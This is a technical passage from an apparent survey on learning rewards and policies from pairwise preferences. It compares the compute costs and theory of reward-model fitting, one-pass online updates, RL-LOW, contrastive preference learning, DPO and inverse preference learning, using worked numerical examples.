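For reward models, researchers often fix the number of passes over the data instead of the number of updates, which makes the computation proportional to M. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained every reward model in the *PrefMoE* comparison for 10,000 passes and kept the version that predicted held-out verdicts best. They trained one baseline on 2,000 pairs of 200-step segments, or 400 steps per pair, so 10,000 passes required 8 billion evaluations of each network in the model. Labelling a million transitions afterwards adds only a million evaluations per network.

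By this count, the reward fit processes about 30 times as many steps as a million updates of implicit Q-learning. But it takes only about 80,000 updates, because each minibatch of 256 pairs contains over 100,000 steps. When networks are small, a graphics card processes such a minibatch in parallel, and the fixed overhead of each update takes up much of the time. The reward fit can therefore finish first, even though it does more arithmetic.

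### Why an accurate fit takes M log M time

Computing one gradient takes time proportional to M, but a single gradient step doesn't complete the fit. Li and colleagues explain where the extra factor of log M comes from when the reward is linear:

1. On a well-behaved convex loss, each gradient step reduces the remaining error by a constant factor. Reaching an error of ε takes a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε).
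2. M noisy verdicts determine the weights only roughly, so an exact minimum would be wasted effort. Setting ε = 1/M makes the optimisation error small enough not to dominate the statistical error.
3. The fit therefore needs about log M steps, each of which covers M pairs.

In the example with ten comparisons of cans, each update left about 36% of the previous error. At that rate, reducing an error of 1 to one thousandth takes about 7 updates, and to one millionth about 14. A dataset a thousand times larger therefore needs only about twice as many passes.

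The constant factor in step 1 can matter more than the logarithm. It depends on the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest, and near-certain verdicts make the smallest curvature tiny. The slope of the logistic curve lies between 1/κ and 1/4, so flattening alone can multiply this ratio by κ/4. For differences in return of up to 5, κ/4 is about 37, so plain gradient descent may need 37 times as many passes. Features that vary on very different scales slow it down further. If the loss has no curvature in some direction, the argument holds only with a penalty on the weights.

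The argument doesn't hold for a neural network, because its loss isn't convex. A practical substitute is to make a fixed number of passes over the data and check the result on held-out verdicts.

### Refitting as comparisons arrive

One fit is enough when all M labels exist at the start. The learner may need to refit when labels arrive over time, or when it uses the current reward model to choose the next pair from the recordings. Fitting the first t pairs takes time of order t log t, so if the learner refits after every label, summing from t = 1 to M gives about half of M² log M.

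The program also has to keep every pair. In ordinary linear regression, it could compress the old data into a d × d matrix and a vector of length d, because the squared error is quadratic in the weights. The logistic loss has no such summary, because a pair's contribution to the gradient, (σ(θ · x_i) − y_i) x_i, changes differently for each pair as θ changes. An exact refit must therefore reuse all the earlier pairs. One-pass methods avoid this by approximating the old losses with a quadratic.

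Suppose 30,000 pairs arrive in batches of 1,000, and after each batch the program makes one pass over everything received so far. It evaluates 1,000 pairs after the first batch, 2,000 after the second and 30,000 after the last, for a total of 465,000. Using each pair only once would take 30,000 evaluations. Other schedules give very different totals:

| When the program refits | Number of fits | Pair evaluations |
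|---|---|---|
| Never; it uses each pair once | – | 30,000 |
| After 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 30,000 pairs | 6 | 61,000 |
| After every 1,000 pairs | 30 | 465,000 |
| After every 100 pairs | 300 | 4,515,000 |
| After every pair | 30,000 | 450,015,000 |

These totals assume one pass over the data per refit. An accurate fit would need several passes, though fewer if it starts from the previous weights. A larger fixed batch size divides the total by a constant factor, but the growth is still quadratic. Refitting only when the data have doubled removes the quadratic growth, but leaves the reward model out of date for longer and longer periods.

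An outdated model matters when the learner uses it to choose questions. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) describes the trade-off. If the learner retrains and searches for a new question after every answer, the judge has to wait, and the paper reports that participants in an earlier study complained about the speed. If the learner chooses many questions at once, it can't use the first answers to choose the later questions, so it may need more answers in total.

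The measured savings from avoiding refits are smaller than the table might suggest. Li and colleagues let a learner choose 6,400 pairs, eight at a time. Training took about 4,900 seconds with maximum likelihood fitting and about 1,500 with their one-pass update. A full pass over all earlier pairs in each of the 800 rounds would have required about 400 times as many pair evaluations as a single pass. The threefold difference in time suggests that each refit did much less than a full pass, or that other computation took most of the time in both cases.

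### Many pairs from few segments

The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of segments. In one test, Yang and colleagues drew 2,000 pairs from 400 segments of 25 steps. Those segments allow 400 × 399 / 2 = 79,800 distinct pairs, and a scripted judge could label all of them with almost no computation.

The extra labels carry little information relative to their number. If the judge never makes mistakes and has no ties, all 79,800 verdicts follow from one ranking of the 400 segments, which a standard sorting algorithm can find with at most about 3,100 comparisons. If the judge makes random mistakes, more verdicts help average out the errors, but they still cover the same 10,000 transitions. For a linear reward, the vectors x_i span at most 399 directions, however many pairs the judge labels. With 4,096 features, the comparisons would therefore give no information about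 at least 3,697 directions.

An error bound that treats every pair as an independent sample would be too optimistic here. Testing the reward model on randomly held-out pairs is also too optimistic, because the segments in those pairs also appear in the training pairs. Holding out whole segments gives a more accurate test.

Shared segments reduce the amount of computation. A program can run the network once on each of the 400 segments, store the 400 returns and subtract them to get each pair's difference. In the backward pass, it sums the derivatives of the loss with respect to each segment's return over all the pairs that include the segment, then runs the network backwards once per segment. A gradient over all 79,800 pairs then takes 10,000 step evaluations instead of about 4 million. The reduction is smaller with random minibatches, which contain fewer pairs that share a segment.

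### Gaussian processes

For some preference models, the computation grows much faster than M log M. One example is a Gaussian process, in which a function chosen by the designer sets the covariance between the returns of any two segments, and similar segments are expected to have similar returns. The reward does not need a fixed form such as a weighted sum of features. With n distinct segments, the covariances form an n × n matrix. Exact inference solves a system of equations with this matrix, which takes about n³/3 arithmetic operations and memory for n² numbers. If no segment appears twice, n = 2M, so twice as many comparisons take eight times as long and need four times the memory.

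This calculation is exact only for numerical scores with Gaussian noise. When the data are pairwise preferences, the distribution over rewards has no simple formula. A common method approximates it by finding the most probable returns and fitting a Gaussian around them. This takes several rounds, and the computation in each round grows with the cube of the amount of data.

The cubic growth hardly matters for the usual human-labelled sets. Each round takes about 330 million operations with 500 pairs and 1,000 segments, but 72 trillion with 30,000 pairs and 60,000 segments, when the matrix also occupies about 29 gigabytes. Refitting after every answer would add another factor of M unless the program could update its previous solution. Biyik and colleagues mention that retraining only once per batch is especially useful for Gaussian processes.

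The usual approximations avoid the full matrix:

- Inducing points summarise the data through m representative segments, with m much smaller than n. The time falls to order nm² and the memory to order nm. With 60,000 segments and 200 inducing points, nm² is 2.4 billion.
- Random features replace the covariance function with a list of d features whose products approximate it. The model then becomes the linear one, with the linear model's costs.
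- Minibatch training adjusts the inducing-point summary using a few pairs at a time, so the cost of one update no longer depends on n.

All three lose detail. Using too few inducing points or features blurs the reward and can distort the model's uncertainty estimates. Those estimates are a main reason to choose a Gaussian process, and a pessimistic planner would rely on them.

### Problems that are hard at any size

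More data make all these calculations slower, but in a predictable way. The nested worst-case planning in FREEHAND is hard even with little data, because its search for the least favourable reward function that fits the comparisons is non-convex. Using 50 comparisons instead of 50,000 cuts the time needed to check whether a reward function fits them to a thousandth, but neither this nor a faster way of processing comparisons makes the search convex.

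OPAC avoids this search. Ren and Xie note that using comparisons instead of numerical scores changes only its reward loss, so the rest of the planning takes the same amount of computation.

### Measured times

In language models, policy optimisation usually takes longer than fitting the reward. The standard algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them and the program adjusts the policy. In the experiments in *A Long Way to Go* (2023), fitting a reward model took one to six hours on two graphics cards, depending on the dataset, and a PPO run took 12 to 18 hours.

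Newer figures vary more. In *AutoRule* (2025), training a reward model and running PPO took about two hours each on eight graphics cards. With GRPO, which scores several answers to each prompt against one another, the policy stage took four hours for one episode of training and 13 hours for two.

A short policy run can take less compute than the reward fit. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) lists times for several models on the same type of graphics card. On a dialogue dataset, one reward model took 67 minutes on two cards (134 card-minutes) and PPO took 29 minutes on four (116 card-minutes). On a summarisation dataset, PPO took more compute than the reward model, at 106 card-minutes compared with 72. PPO stopped after 10,000 episodes, so adding comparisons would lengthen each pass of the reward fit but leave PPO's compute about the same.

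Writing the answers takes most of the time in the policy stage, because a language model produces them one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *RLHFSpec* (2025) reports that it takes more than 68.4% of the running time. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), it took 81% of a typical training step for a model with eight billion parameters and 87% for one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning in that project used 1,697 GPU-hours, compared with 327 for continued pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation combined. The project's rewards came from automatic checks of the answers, so its figures don't include fitting a reward model.

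The results for language models don't apply directly to robots. Offline reinforcement learning trains on recorded actions without generating trajectories, so it avoids the part of PPO that takes the most computation. For control tasks, *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that training a reward model took about 30 minutes on a quarter of a powerful graphics card, and training a policy with that model took about an hour on much cheaper hardware, two processor cores. These experiments did not specifically test offline algorithms.

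Separate measurements give a similar ratio for the offline pipeline. Kim and colleagues trained Preference Transformer on 1,000 comparisons in under ten minutes, and Kostrikov and colleagues ran a million updates of implicit Q-learning in 20 minutes. The two groups used different machines, and training a reward model for 10,000 passes could easily take longer than training the policy. These figures are too few to show that either stage generally takes most of the computation in control tasks.

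Repeated runs often add more computation than the choice between stages. *ResponseRank* used 240 reward models and 240 policies for its control results. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an open language model with 32 billion parameters, the developers ran each stage of post-training several times to find good settings. Testing learning rates for DPO took about 18 hours on 64 graphics cards per run, and cluster faults stretched the work over several days.

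## Updating the reward estimate in one pass

When comparisons keep arriving, an exact refit has to go back over all the earlier ones. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) avoid this with a one-pass update for linear rewards, which uses each comparison once and then discards it. They first presented the update as part of a pipeline for training language models. The latest version of the paper, from October 2025, is retitled *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling*, where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The method saves the most work when data arrive over time, which is what "online" means in the title.

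### From a full refit to a single step

Let θ_t be the weights before comparison t arrives, x_t the difference in features between its two trajectories, and y_t the verdict. An exact fit with a penalty on the weights would minimise (λ/2)‖θ‖² + ℓ₁(θ) + … + ℓ_t(θ), where ℓ_i is the cross-entropy loss for pair i. Li and colleagues replace this with a calculation that no longer needs the earlier pairs:

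1. Summarise the past losses. Near its minimum, their sum is shaped like a bowl, so the algorithm keeps only the position of the bottom, θ_t, and the curvature. The curvature is a d × d matrix,

   Λ_t = λI + Σ_{i<t} σ′(θ_{i+1} · x_i) x_i x_iᵀ,

   where I is the identity matrix and σ′ is the slope of the logistic curve. The quadratic (1/2η)(θ − θ_t)ᵀ Λ_t (θ − θ_t) then stands in for all the earlier losses, with η as a step size.

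2. Approximate the newest loss to second order around θ_t. This takes its gradient, g_t = (σ(θ_t · x_t) − y_t) x_t, and its curvature, h_t x_t x_tᵀ, where h_t = σ′(θ_t · x_t).

3. Add the two quadratics and minimise. Setting the gradient of the sum to zero gives

   θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η (Λ_t + η h_t x_t x_tᵀ)⁻¹ g_t.

4. If θ_{t+1} is longer than the permitted bound B, move it to the nearest permitted weights, measuring distance with the matrix from step 3. Then add the slope at the new weights to the summary: Λ_{t+1} = Λ_t + σ′(θ_{t+1} · x_t) x_t x_tᵀ.

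This update is a form of online mirror descent, a general method in which each step minimises an approximation of the newest loss plus a penalty for moving away from the current estimate. In ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the penalty is the same in every direction. Here the matrix makes the penalty larger in directions that many earlier comparisons covered, so one new comparison can't undo what was learned from hundreds of others.

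The quadratic summary comes from a 2022 method by Louis Faury and colleagues, which keeps the newest loss exact. No formula then gives the minimum, so the computer has to iterate for every pair, and the total time is again of order M log M. In 2023, Yu-Jie Zhang and Masashi Sugiyama introduced the second-order approximation, which needs only one step per pair.

### Two updates by hand

Suppose the data has one feature, the number of cans in the bin, and the first two verdicts both favour the trajectory with one more can. Then x = 1 and y = 1 both times. We set η = λ = 1 to keep the arithmetic easy, although the theorem requires other values.

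At θ = 0, the predicted probability is 0.5, so the gradient is −0.5 and the slope is 0.25. The weight moves by 0.5 / 1.25 to 0.40. At this new weight the slope is 0.24, which raises Λ from 1 to 1.24. For the second verdict, the predicted probability is 0.599 and the gradient is −0.401. The weight moves by 0.401 / 1.48 = 0.27, to about 0.67.

| After | One-pass weight | Λ | Exact fit with the same penalty |
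|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One label | 0.400 | 1.24 | 0.401 |
| Two labels | 0.671 | 1.46 | 0.675 |

The approximation is very close here. Without the curvature of the newest loss, the first step would have gone to 0.50.

The result of a single pass depends on the order of the data, unlike that of an exact fit. If the eight verdicts for more cans come first and the two against come last, the final weight is 0.88. In the reverse order, it is 0.89. The exact fit with the same penalty gives 0.90. All three are well below the unpenalised value of 1.39 because the penalty is strong for a dataset of only ten pairs.

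The theorem uses much larger values of η and λ than the experiments do, and together they make the updates much smaller. If no feature vector is longer than L, Li and colleagues set η = ½ log 2 + BL + 1 and λ = 84√2 η (dL² + BL³). With one feature and B = L = 1, η is about 2.3 and λ about 560. Each can comparison adds at most 0.25 to Λ, so it would take more than 2,000 of them to contribute as much as the initial λ. With 4,096 features, λ is about 1.1 million, and 30,000 updates could move the weights a total distance of at most 0.12. These values make the proof work but are impractical for training.

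### The confidence set and the policy rule

The matrix Λ_t also shows how uncertain the weights are. The confidence set contains every θ that satisfies

‖θ − θ_t‖_Λ ≤ β_t, where β_t is of order √d (log(t/δ))².

Here ‖v‖_Λ is the square root of vᵀ Λ_t v. The set is an ellipsoid around the current weights, narrow in directions that the comparisons covered well. If the verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry model, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true weights lie in the set after every update.

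To choose a policy, let v(π) be the average feature vector of the answers that π gives. The pessimistic rule picks the policy with the highest value of

θ_t · v(π) − β_t √(v(π)ᵀ Λ_t⁻¹ v(π)).

This is the lowest value of π over the ellipsoid. The rule has the same form as Zhu and colleagues' rule for linear rewards, but the size of the penalty depends on how informative the verdicts were as well as which features they compared. The penalty applies to the average over all prompts, so a program can't choose the best answer to each prompt separately.

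The can example uses β = 1 for illustration. After two labels, a policy that delivers one can has a low estimate of 0.67 − 0.83 = −0.16. If doing nothing scores 0, the rule selects doing nothing. After ten labels, the last two of which are against delivery, Λ is 2.93 and the low estimate is 0.88 − 0.58 = 0.30, so the rule selects delivering the can.

Li and colleagues prove that the chosen policy falls short of the best one by at most about 2β_t √(v*ᵀ Λ_t⁻¹ v*), where v* is the best policy's average feature vector.

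### The improvement of √κ

Let V be the plain sum of x_i x_iᵀ plus λI. Measured with V and leaving out logarithms, the error bound for maximum likelihood is of order κ√d. The one-pass bound is of order √d, but it measures the error with Λ. Every slope in Λ is at least 1/κ, so Λ is at least V/κ in every direction. A length measured with V is therefore at most √κ times the same length measured with Λ, which gives

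‖θ_t − θ*‖_V ≤ order of √(κd).

The new bound is smaller by a factor of √κ, and the difference can be larger because many pairs have a slope well above the minimum. Li and colleagues estimated κ during training at about 172, with a standard deviation of 85. At that value, √κ is about 13, and the most one-sided pair has a predicted preference probability of about 99.4%.

But the logarithms matter for datasets of realistic size. With 30,000 pairs and δ = 0.05, the factor (log(t/δ))² is about 177, much more than the 13 gained from κ. The result describes how the bound grows as verdicts become more certain, but it doesn't show that the one-pass estimate is more accurate than the maximum likelihood fit. In the can example, the one-pass estimate was just a good approximation to the penalised version of that fit.

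### How much the method saves

The saving depends on how often the learner would otherwise refit. Looking only at the number of comparisons, the totals are:

| Situation | Maximum likelihood | One-pass update | Factor saved in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fit to a fixed dataset | M log M | M | log M |
| A new fit after each of M labels | M² log M | M | M log M |

For 30,000 pairs, log M is about 10 and M log M is about 300,000.

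In a strict batch problem, updating in one pass saves only a logarithmic factor in time and no real storage, because the dataset exists anyway. It saves much more of both when the learner would otherwise refit after every label. Li and colleagues prove that, when the learner chooses the pairs itself, the policy's shortfall is of order d√(κ/M), the same order as for an earlier method that refits by maximum likelihood every time.

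Compared with refitting only when the data have doubled, the one-pass update saves a modest factor and keeps the estimate current between refits.

### What a constant cost hides

The ten-thousandth comparison takes no longer to process than the first, but the time for each update depends heavily on the number of features. With d = 4,096 features, Λ has about 16.8 million entries and takes up 67 megabytes at four bytes each. Storing the feature differences of all M pairs instead would take M × 4,096 numbers, so the matrix saves memory only when there are more than 4,096 pairs.

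Inverting such a matrix from scratch takes on the order of d³ operations, or about 69 billion. Each comparison changes Λ in only one direction, so the Sherman–Morrison formula can update the inverse in about d² operations. The projection in step 4 can bring the total back to the order of d³. *Generalized Linear Bandits* (2025), which uses the same kind of update for a broader family of response curves, counts d³ operations per step because the estimate has to stay within a ball.

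Even at d² per comparison, 30,000 updates take about 500 billion multiplications, while ten passes of gradient descent over the same pairs take about 2.5 billion. For a single fit to a fixed dataset with this many features, the exact one-pass method requires far more arithmetic than the gradient descent it replaces, unless gradient descent needs about 2,000 passes.

Both figures are small compared with the work of computing the features. A language model with eight billion parameters needs roughly 16 billion operations per token, so processing one answer of a few hundred tokens takes more arithmetic than all 30,000 updates. If the features stay fixed, storing them after they are first computed saves much more time than changing the fitting method.

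For language models, Li and colleagues avoid building the matrix. The update requires only the vector u that solves (Λ_t + η h_t x_t x_tᵀ) u = g_t. The conjugate gradient method can find u from products of the matrix with a few vectors, and automatic differentiation can compute the product of a loss's Hessian with a vector without building the Hessian. Li and colleagues use three conjugate gradient steps, each of which takes time proportional to d.

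Λ_t contains the curvature of past comparisons, which the program has discarded, so the practical version uses the curvature of the current batch plus a multiple of the identity matrix that grows during training, up to 0.8. A single number replaces the record of which directions earlier comparisons covered. If a batch contains one pair and the reward is linear, the step points in the same direction as a stochastic gradient step and differs only in length. With eight pairs, the curvature can also change the direction, but only based on those eight pairs.

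The practical version therefore lacks the matrix on which the confidence set, the policy rule and the √κ result all depend. It also selects pairs without this matrix. In the experiments, the learner chooses the answers with the highest and lowest predicted rewards, whereas in theory it should choose the pair with the most uncertain difference in reward.

### Experiments with language models

The main tests use features from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, and comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset with about 64,000 prompts. GPT-4, another language model, rated four answers to each prompt. Each pair consists of the top-rated answer and one of the other three, picked at random.

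In the fixed-data test, Li and colleagues trained on 30,000 randomly chosen pairs. The one-pass method reached a lower loss sooner than maximum likelihood with plain stochastic gradient descent, and it predicted more of the held-out preferences correctly. Its lead was smaller when both methods used Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Li and colleagues suggest that Adam already captures some of the curvature. Much of the original lead may therefore reflect the baseline's slow optimiser.

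They measured training time in a test that limited the learner to 6,400 pairs, and repeated the test with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Accuracy is the share of held-out verdicts that the reward model predicted correctly.

| Method | Llama accuracy | Llama time | Qwen accuracy | Qwen time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, random pairs | 69.51% | 4,876 s | 67.36% | 4,653 s |
| Maximum likelihood, selected pairs | 69.82% | 4,982 s | 67.25% | 4,701 s |
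| One-pass, random pairs | 68.97% | 1,456 s | 66.80% | 1,312 s |
| One-pass, selected pairs | 70.43% | 1,489 s | 67.11% | 1,325 s |

The one-pass method cuts training time by a factor of 3.3 to 3.6 in every comparison, a saving of about 70%, with little or no loss of accuracy. With selected pairs, it is 0.6 percentage points more accurate on Llama and 0.1 points less accurate on Qwen. With random pairs, which isolate the effect of the update, it is about half a point less accurate on both models. The reported variation is 0.3 to 0.6 points for each figure, so these differences are small, but they fit what one would expect of an approximation.

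The reward model's accuracy is also only an intermediate measure, because a policy can exploit the errors that remain.

### A formula from win counts

RL-LOW, the closed-form method of Chen and Tan, also avoids iteration. The name refers to "locally optimal weights", and the calculation has four steps:

1. For each pair of actions p that the judge compared in the same state, count the comparisons, n_p, and compute the share b_p that the first action won.
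2. If no difference in reward can exceed D, limit the share to between 1/(1 + e^D) and 1/(1 + e^(−D)). This keeps the next step finite when all the verdicts agree.
3. Reverse the Bradley–Terry formula. The estimated difference in reward is log(b_p / (1 − b_p)).
4. Combine these estimates by weighted least squares:

   θ̂ = (Σ n_p x_p x_pᵀ)⁻¹ Σ n_p x_p log(b_p / (1 − b_p)).

Suppose a judge preferred carrying a can to dragging it in 8 out of 10 comparisons, dragging to throwing in 6 out of 10, and carrying to throwing in 7 out of 10. The direct estimate of the difference in reward between carrying and throwing is log(7/3), or 0.85. An indirect estimate adds the difference between carrying and dragging to the difference between dragging and throwing, which gives log 4 + log 1.5, or 1.79. Because the indirect estimate combines two noisy estimates, RL-LOW gives it half the weight of the direct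 one if each action has its own feature. The combined estimate is ⅔ × 0.85 + ⅓ × 1.79, or about 1.16.

The total work is of order Md² + d³. Because the formula uses only the counts, a program could also update the estimate as labels arrive. The order of the labels would not affect the result, but the program would have to keep a count for every distinct pair of actions.

The formula is biased without repeated comparisons of the same actions. Suppose D = 5 and the judge prefers one action with probability 0.8. After many comparisons, step 3 gives about 1.39. If every pair gets only one comparison, each estimate is either 5 or −5, averaging 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3. Adding more pairs with one comparison each doesn't remove this bias. The version of UltraFeedback that Li and colleagues used has one pair per prompt, so RL-LOW would be a poor choice there.

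In exchange, Chen and Tan prove an unusually fast rate. With two actions whose rewards differ by Δ, the expected loss from choosing the worse one falls like exp(−cMΔ²), where c is a constant. The usual bounds fall only like 1/√M because they also cover problems in which Δ is tiny. For a wide class of problems with any number of actions, Chen and Tan show that no algorithm can improve the exponent by more than a constant factor. The rate depends on coverage, meaning that the compared pairs must determine the difference in reward between every two actions in a state. Otherwise, no algorithm can be sure of finding the best action, however much data it has, and RL-LOW has no pessimistic rule for such cases.

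Chen and Tan tested the method on an artificial problem with two states, ten actions in each and five features. RL-LOW did better than a pessimistic maximum likelihood method when there were more than about 150 comparisons, but worse when there were few. Even 150 comparisons is fewer than two for each pair of actions. RL-LOW could do well with so little repetition because the rewards ranged only from 0.55 to 1, so the judge never preferred an action with a probability above 0.61. The logistic curve is almost straight in that range, so using single comparisons scales all the reward differences by about the same factor and leaves the ranking of the actions intact. Tasks where the judge has stronger preferences would be a harder test.

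### Changing features and longer tasks

Both methods assume that the reward is linear in fixed features. If a neural network keeps training all its layers, the same pair has a different x_i after every update. The directions in the matrix Λ then no longer correspond to the current features, and the program can't recompute Λ without the old pairs. Li and colleagues list changing features as an open problem. They tried their practical version on every weight of a reward model with about one billion parameters, and it performed about as well as maximum likelihood, but the theory doesn't cover this case.

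*Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent* (2026) handles changing weights by shrinking the old curvature before each update, replacing Λ with γΛ + (1 − γ)λI for some γ slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, an observation from 100 rounds ago counts about 37% as much as it did originally. The same idea could help a learner follow a judge whose taste drifts, although the paper's algorithm learns from numerical rewards for actions it chooses. It would only partly help with changing features, because the old curvature fades but still refers to the old features.

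Li and colleagues' guarantees also apply to a single decision, such as one answer to a prompt. The reward update extends easily to trajectories, because x_t can be the difference between two sums of features over H steps. The bound L on the features then becomes HL, so the theorem's λ grows at least as fast as H³.

Choosing a policy is harder because the pessimistic rule needs the average feature total of every policy it considers, which depends on how the environment responds to actions. Chen and Tan extend RL-LOW to tasks with many steps by assuming that the transition probabilities are known, then running a standard planning algorithm on the estimated rewards. They note that this assumption suits a language model that writes one token at a time, since the next state is the old text with the new token added. There is no such rule for where a can will land when a robot arm drops it, so the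 robot would still need one of the offline planning methods. A faster reward update would not change that part of the computation.

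## Training the policy directly on the comparisons

Other methods remove the reward model, the reinforcement learning that follows it, or both. Contrastive preference learning (CPL; Hejna, Rafailov et al., 2024) removes both and trains only a policy. Its loss is almost the same as the loss for fitting a reward model, but with log-probabilities of actions in place of rewards.

### From return to regret

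CPL makes a different assumption about how the judge compares clips. Suppose the robot arm earns a reward of 1 when the can lands in the bin and 0 otherwise, and two clips end before that happens. In the first clip the arm carries the can towards the bin, and in the second it carries the can away. Both returns are zero, so a model based on returns predicts that the judge is equally likely to choose either clip, although almost anyone would prefer the first.

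The regret model compares each action with the best the arm could have done. Let V* and Q* be the values of states and actions under the optimal policy. The advantage A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s) is zero for an optimal action and negative for a worse one. Regret is the advantage with its sign reversed. The model reads

P(judge prefers segment 1 to segment 2) = σ(Σ₁ A*(s, a) − Σ₂ A*(s, a)),

where Σ₁ and Σ₂ sum over the steps of each segment. If carrying the can away costs 0.5 per step for four steps and carrying it towards the bin costs nothing, the judge picks the better clip with probability σ(2), or 0.88. In the 2022 test of both models, regret was the better predictor of people's choices.

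### From advantage to log-probability

Computing an advantage normally requires planning, because it depends on everything that could happen afterwards. CPL avoids this by borrowing a result from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the policy earns a small bonus for acting randomly. At each step, the bonus adds −α log π(a | s) to the reward, where α is a small positive number. The derivation has five steps:

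1. In each state, the optimal policy chooses its probabilities to maximise Σ π(a | s) [Q*(s, a) − α log π(a | s)] over the actions a, and the probabilities have to sum to 1.
2. At the maximum, Q*(s, a) − α log π*(a | s) has the same value for every action. Otherwise, moving some probability from one action to another would raise the total.
3. The average of that common value over the actions is the maximum itself, which is V*(s). Therefore Q*(s, a) − α log π*(a | s) = V*(s), which rearranges to

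   A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s).

4. Substituting this into the regret model gives the probability of a verdict in terms of the optimal policy alone:

   P(judge prefers segment 1 to segment 2) = σ(α Σ₁ log π*(a | s) − α Σ₂ log π*(a | s)).

5. CPL replaces the unknown π* with a trainable policy π and makes the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. With Σ₊ for the preferred segment and Σ₋ for the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

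   −log σ(α Σ₊ log π(a | s) − α Σ₋ log π(a | s)).

A policy's probabilities must sum to 1 in every state, a constraint that doesn't apply to the outputs of a reward network. This constraint removes the arbitrary constant that comparisons leave undetermined in a reward. It also means every policy CPL could learn is optimal for some reward function, since α log π is such a reward. Training a separate advantage network would require enforcing the same constraint explicitly, which is intractable when actions are continuous.

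Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy from unlimited comparisons if the judge follows the regret model. The loss is convex in the log-probabilities, though not in the weights of a neural network that produces them.

The loss contains no value function, transition model or next state, so information about long-term consequences comes only from the judge's preferences. A judge who sees a good grasp has to recognise that it makes success more likely, even if the clip ends before the arm reaches the bin. CPL uses less computation partly because it relies on the judge to assess these consequences.

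### One pair of two-step segments

Suppose the policy has two possible actions in each state, and let α = 1. Both segments start with the gripper above the can. In the preferred segment, the arm lowers the gripper and then grasps the can. In the rejected segment, the arm backs away and then waits.

The policy currently gives the preferred actions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and the rejected ones 0.5 and 0.8. Adding the logarithms of probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so the totals are log 0.20 for the preferred actions and log 0.40 for the rejected ones. The predicted probability of the judge's verdict is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.40), or 1/3, and the loss is log 3, or 1.10.

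The derivative of the loss with respect to the difference in totals is 1/3 − 1 = −2/3. The table shows the result of one gradient step of size 0.5 on the scores that the policy converts into probabilities.

| State | Action | Segment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the can | Lower the gripper | Preferred | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Above the can | Back away | Rejected | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| At the can | Grasp | Preferred | 0.40 | 0.50 |
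| Away from the can | Wait | Rejected | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The predicted probability of the verdict rises to 0.56, and the loss falls to 0.59. The policy changes most at the shared state because the pair gives evidence about both actions there. As in a reward fit, the verdict doesn't indicate which of the two steps impressed the judge, so the update makes both preferred actions more likely.

The update evaluates the policy at four steps. One pass over M pairs of H-step segments takes 2MH policy evaluations, which is as many evaluations as one pass of fitting a neural reward model takes. No planning stage follows.

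### Direct preference optimisation

When a language model answers a prompt, the segment has one step, and both answers start from the same state. The advantage is then the reward minus V*(s), and V*(s) cancels in the comparison. Regret and reward therefore predict the same preferences.

If a charge for moving away from a reference model π_ref replaces the bonus for randomness, the loss for a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ to prompt x becomes

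−log σ(β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)]),

where β sets the size of the charge. This is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023. Hejna and colleagues show that it is the one-step case of their framework.

The usual derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, starts instead from the formula that VPO uses for the best policy under a reward r, π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

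r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so computing it is hopeless, but it cancels because both answers have the same prompt.

As *PILAF* (2025) explains, proximal policy optimisation keeps four networks in a graphics card's memory: the policy, the reward model, the reference model and a value model. DPO needs only the policy and the reference. It also trains on recorded answers, so it avoids the slow step of generating new ones.

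*OffSeeker* (2026) applies the same loss to a language-model agent that does research in many steps. Each of the 21,000 training pairs contains two attempts at the same task, ranked by another language model. The policy's log-probability for an attempt is a sum over the agent's actions, as in CPL. If actions can have random results, an attempt may rank higher through luck, and the loss then makes its actions more likely even if they were poor.

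### A Q-function in place of the reward model

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, remove the reward model but keep reinforcement learning. Their method, IPL, relies on a change of variable similar to APPO's, in which a Q-function implies a reward:

r_Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (average of V(s′) over the next states).

If Q(s, a) is 4.2, V(s′) is 4.0 and γ is 0.99, the implied reward is 0.24. IPL takes the labelled pairs and the unlabelled trajectories, and repeats two updates:

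1. It adds up r_Q along both segments of a labelled pair, applies the usual cross-entropy loss to the difference, and adjusts Q to reduce it.
2. It updates V with the lopsided regression from implicit Q-learning, using labelled and unlabelled data.

IPL then trains the policy by weighted imitation, as in implicit Q-learning. It eliminates one network, along with the need to decide when to stop training that network, but still needs about a million updates.

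The loss also needs a penalty on the average of r_Q². Adding a constant to every reward leaves the predicted verdicts unchanged but, with γ = 0.99, raises every Q-value by 100 times that constant, so Q can drift upwards without limit. When Hejna and Sadigh removed the penalty, the score on one set of hopper recordings fell from 74 to 10. Even with the penalty, training was sometimes unstable because the implied reward keeps changing while the policy learns.

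How much IPL reduces the parameter count depends on the reward model it replaces. IPL had 278,537 parameters, compared with 348,426 for a pipeline with an ordinary reward network and 2,942,218 for one with Preference Transformer. Removing the small reward network reduces the count by 20%, and avoiding the transformer reduces it by about 90%.

### Distances between policies and segments

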